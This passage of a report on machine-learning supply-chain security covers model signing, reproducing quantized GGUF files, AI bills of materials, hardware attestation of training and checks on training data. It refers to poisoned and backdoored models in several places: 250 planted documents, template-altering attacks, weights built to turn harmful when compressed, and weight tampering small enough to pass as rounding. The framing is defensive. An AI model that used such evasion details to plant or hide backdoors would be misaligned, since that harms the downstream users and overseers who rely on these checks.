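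Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that models need this protection too, and they built a library that provides it. They cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that researchers had found, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. Users who expected a signature could detect such an upload because it would lack one. The paper also suggests that hubs could confirm publishers' identities themselves. That would be convenient, but an attacker might then need only a stolen hub login to get a valid signature.

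Signing a model takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B in 1.5 seconds on a large server. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now maintains a common format for signing models of any type or size. It works with Sigstore, ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so a hospital would have to get the firm's certificate through a channel it already trusts.

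Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also worked with Google's Kaggle. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign uploads with a key they manage themselves, but earlier studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of models were signed this way. The Python Package Index dropped a similar feature because few people used it and nobody could verify many of the signatures.

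A signature also gives no protection until someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking models as servers download them is still a manual step, although Red Hat now ships a tool that automates it.

Some publishers sign only part of a model release. Arif and colleagues tested an attack that alters a model's template, and a signature on the weights alone did not stop it. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature when the model runs would have stopped it. The OpenSSF format supports signing the whole release because it covers each file in the model's directory individually.

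### The signed model and the one people run

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, often made by a third party, rather than the weights the developer signed. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature does not show that the copy is faithful to the original. To establish that, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained a usable model file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148. Nineteen model cards (publishers' descriptions of their models) named the version of the compression software, but none fully described how the publisher had built it. GGUF has no standard field for this.

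Missing records do not make a file impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild several four-bit files from one popular publisher, using the same software version and calibration data. These are their results on a standard x86 processor:

| Model | Tensors matched using the model card | Tensors matched after adding the publisher's precision settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
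| Qwen3.5-4B | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 263 of 363 | 363 of 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 170 of 339 | No change, because the publisher used the standard settings |

The publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the file's label suggested. The compressed file lists these choices, so Liu and Tsai could copy them. They never reproduced the Qwen2.5-7B file, probably because its older software adapts to the processor it is compiled on.

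On Apple's processors, rounding caused a further mismatch. Some processors calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding twice gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding once gives 0.0088. Real computers keep many more digits, but the compression software chooses between nearly equal options, so even a tiny difference can change which one it picks.

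A compiler setting that forces separate rounding made the two types of processor agree on nearly every file. It hardly affected quality (perplexity was 10.750 compared with 10.744). The setting did not help with the calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, with its hash.

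Without an exact match, a verifier has to decide how much difference to accept without suspecting tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as rounding, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit.

The hospital firm compresses its own model, so it can record all of these settings. If an outsider repeated the compression and got an identical file, that would prove only that the firm had compressed the model as recorded. The file could still be harmful if the base model's publisher had designed the weights to become harmful when compressed.

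### Build records and lists of ingredients

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known scheme for recording how software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA attestations contain the identity of the build system, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. For a fine-tuned model, the components would include the base model and the dataset.

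SLSA also grades build systems. In the 2021 version, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), level 1 required a basic record, while level 4 required a sealed-off build and review by two people. Later versions reorganised the levels, so a supplier that claims "level 3" should say which version it means. This kind of attestation covers nothing after the build. Neither it nor a Sigstore signature shows which website or registry delivered the file.

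The two main formats for bills of materials are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both began as software formats and now have fields for models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Its 50 elements supplement the usual list of software components and cover the bill itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

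The dataset elements are the most useful for tracing poisoned data. They include the data's origin, how it was collected, processed and labelled, which other datasets it came from, and a hash. But if an image dataset is published as a list of web addresses, a hash of the list would not cover the images, so it would not detect the expired-domain attack. The G7 list also has no separate element for dataset mixing proportions, which the Coalition for Secure AI wants trainers to record in a tamper-evident way.

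The G7 list is voluntary, and it acknowledges that a bill of materials does not protect anyone by itself but has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, predicts that the list will change as the technology does.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that "minimum elements" cannot serve as a minimum if nobody has to provide them. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose a smaller set of elements that companies could supply today. That seems the better starting point, because customers can compare a few precise answers more easily than many vague ones.

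Tools can generate these documents automatically, but only from what the publisher has disclosed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP generator that collects information from a Hugging Face model's card, configuration and other public details. Such a generator can put a publisher's statements into a standard format, but it cannot verify them or discover a dataset that the publisher left out.

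### Attestation by the training machine

Trusted hardware makes it harder for the owner of a training machine to lie about what ran on it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps out other software, including software run by the machine's administrator. The processor can measure the code inside the area and sign the measurement with a key that the administrator cannot read.

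*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel system that uses this for machine learning. It hashes everything that enters a stage, checks the machine, runs the stage inside the protected area, and signs a record of the inputs, the process and the output. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs. A hospital could trace the finished model back through compression and fine-tuning to the base model, as long as every stage had used the system. A public log stores the records so that nobody can change them without being noticed.

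In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The tests fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a system for ranking search results, so they are weak evidence of the overhead in a run on a thousand specialised chips. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that graphics processors and other accelerators did not yet support attestation well. Atlas also excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Users still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever runs the log.

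This approach is most useful against a dishonest cloud provider or insider. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. Atlas could expose such interference if the altered code did not match the team's approved version. But if the team had approved a malicious extension like the one in *(A)iSpy*, the hardware would correctly attest that the approved software had run.

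### Checking a training run afterwards

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method that does not need trusted hardware. The developer gives a verifier the training data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with one another.

The developer must first derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a seed,

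*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, the *d*s are the training examples and *r* is a short random number. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, and with it the entire order. A developer who later invents a cleaner dataset therefore cannot make its order fit the real checkpoints.

The verifier then looks for signs that the model trained on the claimed data. A model is usually best at predicting text it has just seen, so the verifier calculates

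*M* = (average error on text kept out of training) − (error on a training example).

For an example that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints, *M* should jump from the first to the second. Checking 1% of the data this way and testing the order together take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

Finally, the verifier retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the result with the saved checkpoint. This step needs more computing. The main experiment saved 18 checkpoints, so repeating one stretch would take about 5.6% of the original amount. The verifier also needs similar hardware and has to tolerate small differences, because two runs don't produce exactly the same weights even when nobody has cheated.

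These tests caught developers who joined two runs together, invented checkpoints or skipped some of the data. They are much weaker against poisoned data. Retraining revealed extra data when it made up 5% of one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues held only 420,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues say their method does not catch small additions, backdoors inserted through tiny changes to the weights, or some false reports of the settings. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model creates its training data during the run.

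Poisoned pages that an honest developer failed to filter out would also pass every test, though the verifier would at least have the data to search.

But few companies would want to hand over their training data. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to answer narrower questions without revealing the data. The developer hashes the examples, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and publishes it. The developer can later prove whether a given example was in the set while keeping the others secret. Preparing 100 million examples took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

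A proof of whether a document is in a training set could be useful after someone identifies a poisoned web page, because customers could ask whether the developer had trained on it. The proof covers only exact copies, so the answer could be "no" even if the developer had trained on the page with one line removed. It also does not show that the developer trained on the set it described, which would require trusted hardware or a proof of training.

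### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The summary is meant largely for people such as copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work. Naming the main datasets and websites may be enough for that purpose.

A security team needs much more detail than a summary of sources provides. Two developers could both truthfully report that they used Common Crawl, even if only one had collected the 250 poisoned pages. The summary contains no hashes to compare, and it does not show which pages survived filtering or how often the developer repeated them. It can still help a firm choose a base model, for example by showing that two candidates relied on the same dataset.

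Friedman and Leiserson point to another part of the Act, Annex IV, which requires technical documentation on software components, training methods, datasets and their provenance, and testing. This documentation is closer to what a security team needs, though the Act does not specifically require a bill of materials.

### Costs, secrets and recalls

The effort required is a stronger objection to detailed bills of materials than to signing, which takes seconds for most models. For a bill of materials, someone has to collect information from every supplier and keep it current. Friedman and Leiserson warn that without an agreed minimum, companies may spend too little on transparency or waste money on data that does little to manage risk.

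Developers may also reasonably worry that a complete bill of materials would show competitors which suppliers they use and perhaps how they mix their data, and show attackers which supplier to target. But a developer can keep the full record private, publish only its hash, and reveal the relevant part to customers or investigators after an incident. The published hash would prevent the developer from rewriting the record undetected in the meantime.

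The strongest objection is that nobody can verify many of the entries in a bill of materials. If the labelling vendor says that it used no subcontractors, a signature proves only that the vendor said so. A malicious vendor will lie, but the records are most likely to help with careless or compromised vendors, which usually have no reason to lie. If a signed statement is false, it also gives the customer better evidence in a contract dispute.

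The best reason to keep these records is that they help a firm recall models trained on bad data. Suppose the vendor tells the hospital firm in June that an intruder had been able to edit the vendor's files for one week in February. If the firm had recorded the delivery date and hash of every batch, it could identify the suspect notes, find the model versions trained on them and contact the hospitals using those versions. Without the records, it would have to distrust all 40,000 notes and every model it had trained since February.

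The firm should keep these records where the vendor and the training system cannot access them, and practise using them before it has an incident. It could pick one labeller at random and time how long its staff take to identify every model version trained on that person's notes.
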